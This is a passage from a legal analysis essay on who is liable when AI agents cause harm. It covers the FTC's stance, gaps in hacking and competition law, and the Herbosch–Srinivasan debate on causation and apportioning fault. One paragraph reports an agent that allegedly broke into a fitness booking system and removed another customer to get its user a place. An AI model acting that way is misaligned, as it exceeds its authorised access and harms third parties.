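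AB 316's ban on blaming an AI's autonomy is now California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*. It leaves other defences open, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. The installer could not argue that its agent had rounded the figure on its own, but it could still argue that the wholesaler and the pump maker were more to blame. With several companies involved, it would want to make that argument anyway.

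The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) takes a similar view of autonomy. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson compared agents to tools at an event on September 25, 2026, and said that "audit trails tell the real story". Ferguson thinks existing law should suffice for now. PYMNTS, in *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026), interprets this as a warning to businesses that use agents. Zweifel-Keegan expects companies to need detailed logs of who authorized each task and with what limits.

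The comparison with a tool is most convincing when the tool does what someone told it to do, and nobody told six agents to empty a warehouse together. The FTC chair's remarks also don't create a right to compensation, and the agency has been cautious about AI. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the FTC has curtailed cases about what AI products can do but still pursues companies that make false claims about them. Forkast reports that in July 2026 the Congressional Research Service found no federal guidance specifically on AI agents. In Britain, four regulators published a joint statement on October 30 about how existing rules apply to people's personal agents (DRCF, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*, 2026).

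Hacking laws also have a gap. Axios describes an Australian who asked an agent to get them a place in a full fitness class. The agent allegedly broke into the booking system and removed another customer. The main American hacking statute requires a person to access a computer intentionally, and the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that such laws are poorly equipped to deal with agents. The removed customer may find that nobody had the intent such a law requires.

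Competition law has the most trouble with shared harms, because it depends on finding coordination between competitors. EU law covers looser forms of coordination as well as agreements, but in *Wood Pulp* (1993), the EU's Court of Justice held that parallel prices do not prove coordination unless coordination is the only plausible explanation. When two agents set parallel prices, another plausible explanation is that each separately learned to avoid a price war.

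A ban on high prices that companies reach without an agreement would be hard to obey. A foundry can't ignore a competitor's price that it can see, and a court would have to decide what the foundry should have charged. California has a newer law on pricing algorithms that competitors share, but it still applies only where there is a conspiracy or coercion. Germany has a better model for petrol. Since 2023, its competition authority has been able to order remedies in a seriously malfunctioning market even if no company has broken the law. Those remedies could lower future prices, but they would not return €2 to each driver.

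### Whether existing liability law can cope

Herbosch argues that liability law needs careful adjustments for AI agents rather than a new system. Anita Srinivasan, on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog, argues that the law assumes one developer, one user and one agent, and so already doesn't fit systems that combine several companies' agents. The two agree more on some issues than these conclusions suggest.

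Herbosch and Srinivasan hardly disagree about foreseeability, because Srinivasan's argument doesn't depend on it. Herbosch argues that a company only has to foresee the category of harm, in reply to scholars who think that unpredictable software makes harm unforeseeable, so that no one can be negligent. The installer only had to foresee that a wrong pressure limit can make a seal burst, not that this laboratory would flood. Foreseeability would matter more for the repair firms, because a shortage caused by everyone's combined orders may be a category of harm that none of them had considered.

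Herbosch and Srinivasan both see a problem with proving causation. Herbosch points out that a claimant only has to show that a cause is more likely than not, and that some courts compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery when they can't meet that standard. But these doctrines mostly apply to medical malpractice, and Herbosch accepts that other victims will struggle to prove causation. Srinivasan worries mainly about the lack of records of what passed between the agents. Both want better logs, which Herbosch would get mostly through the duty of care and Srinivasan through a statute.

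Srinivasan may overstate how helpless courts are without a record. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and could not say who had caused it. The Supreme Court of California allowed an inference of negligence against all the doctors and nurses in charge of him, which left them to explain what had happened. A court could treat three companies with private logs the same way, but that would be a bigger step because the companies did not work in one room and may not know what happened either.

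They differ most clearly on how to apportion responsibility among the companies. Srinivasan describes three legal doctrines that are hard to apply here. Product liability has rules for makers of components, but they were written for components that someone chose in advance, and it is unclear who "assembled" a product when one agent picked the others while running. The rule that makes an employer answer for its workers requires a principal who authorized the act, and that principal becomes hard to trace as agents delegate to other companies' agents. Joint liability requires evidence of what each company contributed.

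Herbosch largely avoids this problem by treating everyone in the supply chain as a single "developer", and says the same principles would primarily determine their relative liability if they were separate companies. In a footnote, Herbosch adds that the law can often treat them as one because of the Coase theorem, the idea that parties who can bargain cheaply will reach an efficient arrangement whoever is liable at first. But another footnote acknowledges that the theorem lacks adequate evidence and that AI's unpredictability makes it harder to apply. The claim that existing law can cope is therefore untested in the cases where Srinivasan thinks the law fails.

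Joint and several liability would make this disagreement much less important to the laboratory. Once the laboratory has shown that each company was negligent and contributed to the flood, it can collect $900,000 from the solvent ones without knowing anyone's exact share. The pump maker and the installer, which have the logs, then have to argue about their shares. Srinivasan lists this rule as one option, along with proportional fault and a presumption against the developer of the coordinating agent, but doesn't choose between them. For outsiders who suffer injury or property damage, joint liability seems clearly the best of the three, and compulsory insurance would make it less harsh on whichever company is still solvent.

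If the industry had always accepted 3% rounding and each agent did exactly what its company intended, every company would have behaved reasonably and none would have been negligent. Herbosch's stricter rule for developers might not apply to the agents' makers either, because the agents worked as instructed. Better logs would show the laboratory how 10.0 became 10.9, but to recover any of its $900,000, it would still need either strict liability for the companies that used the agents or a fund.
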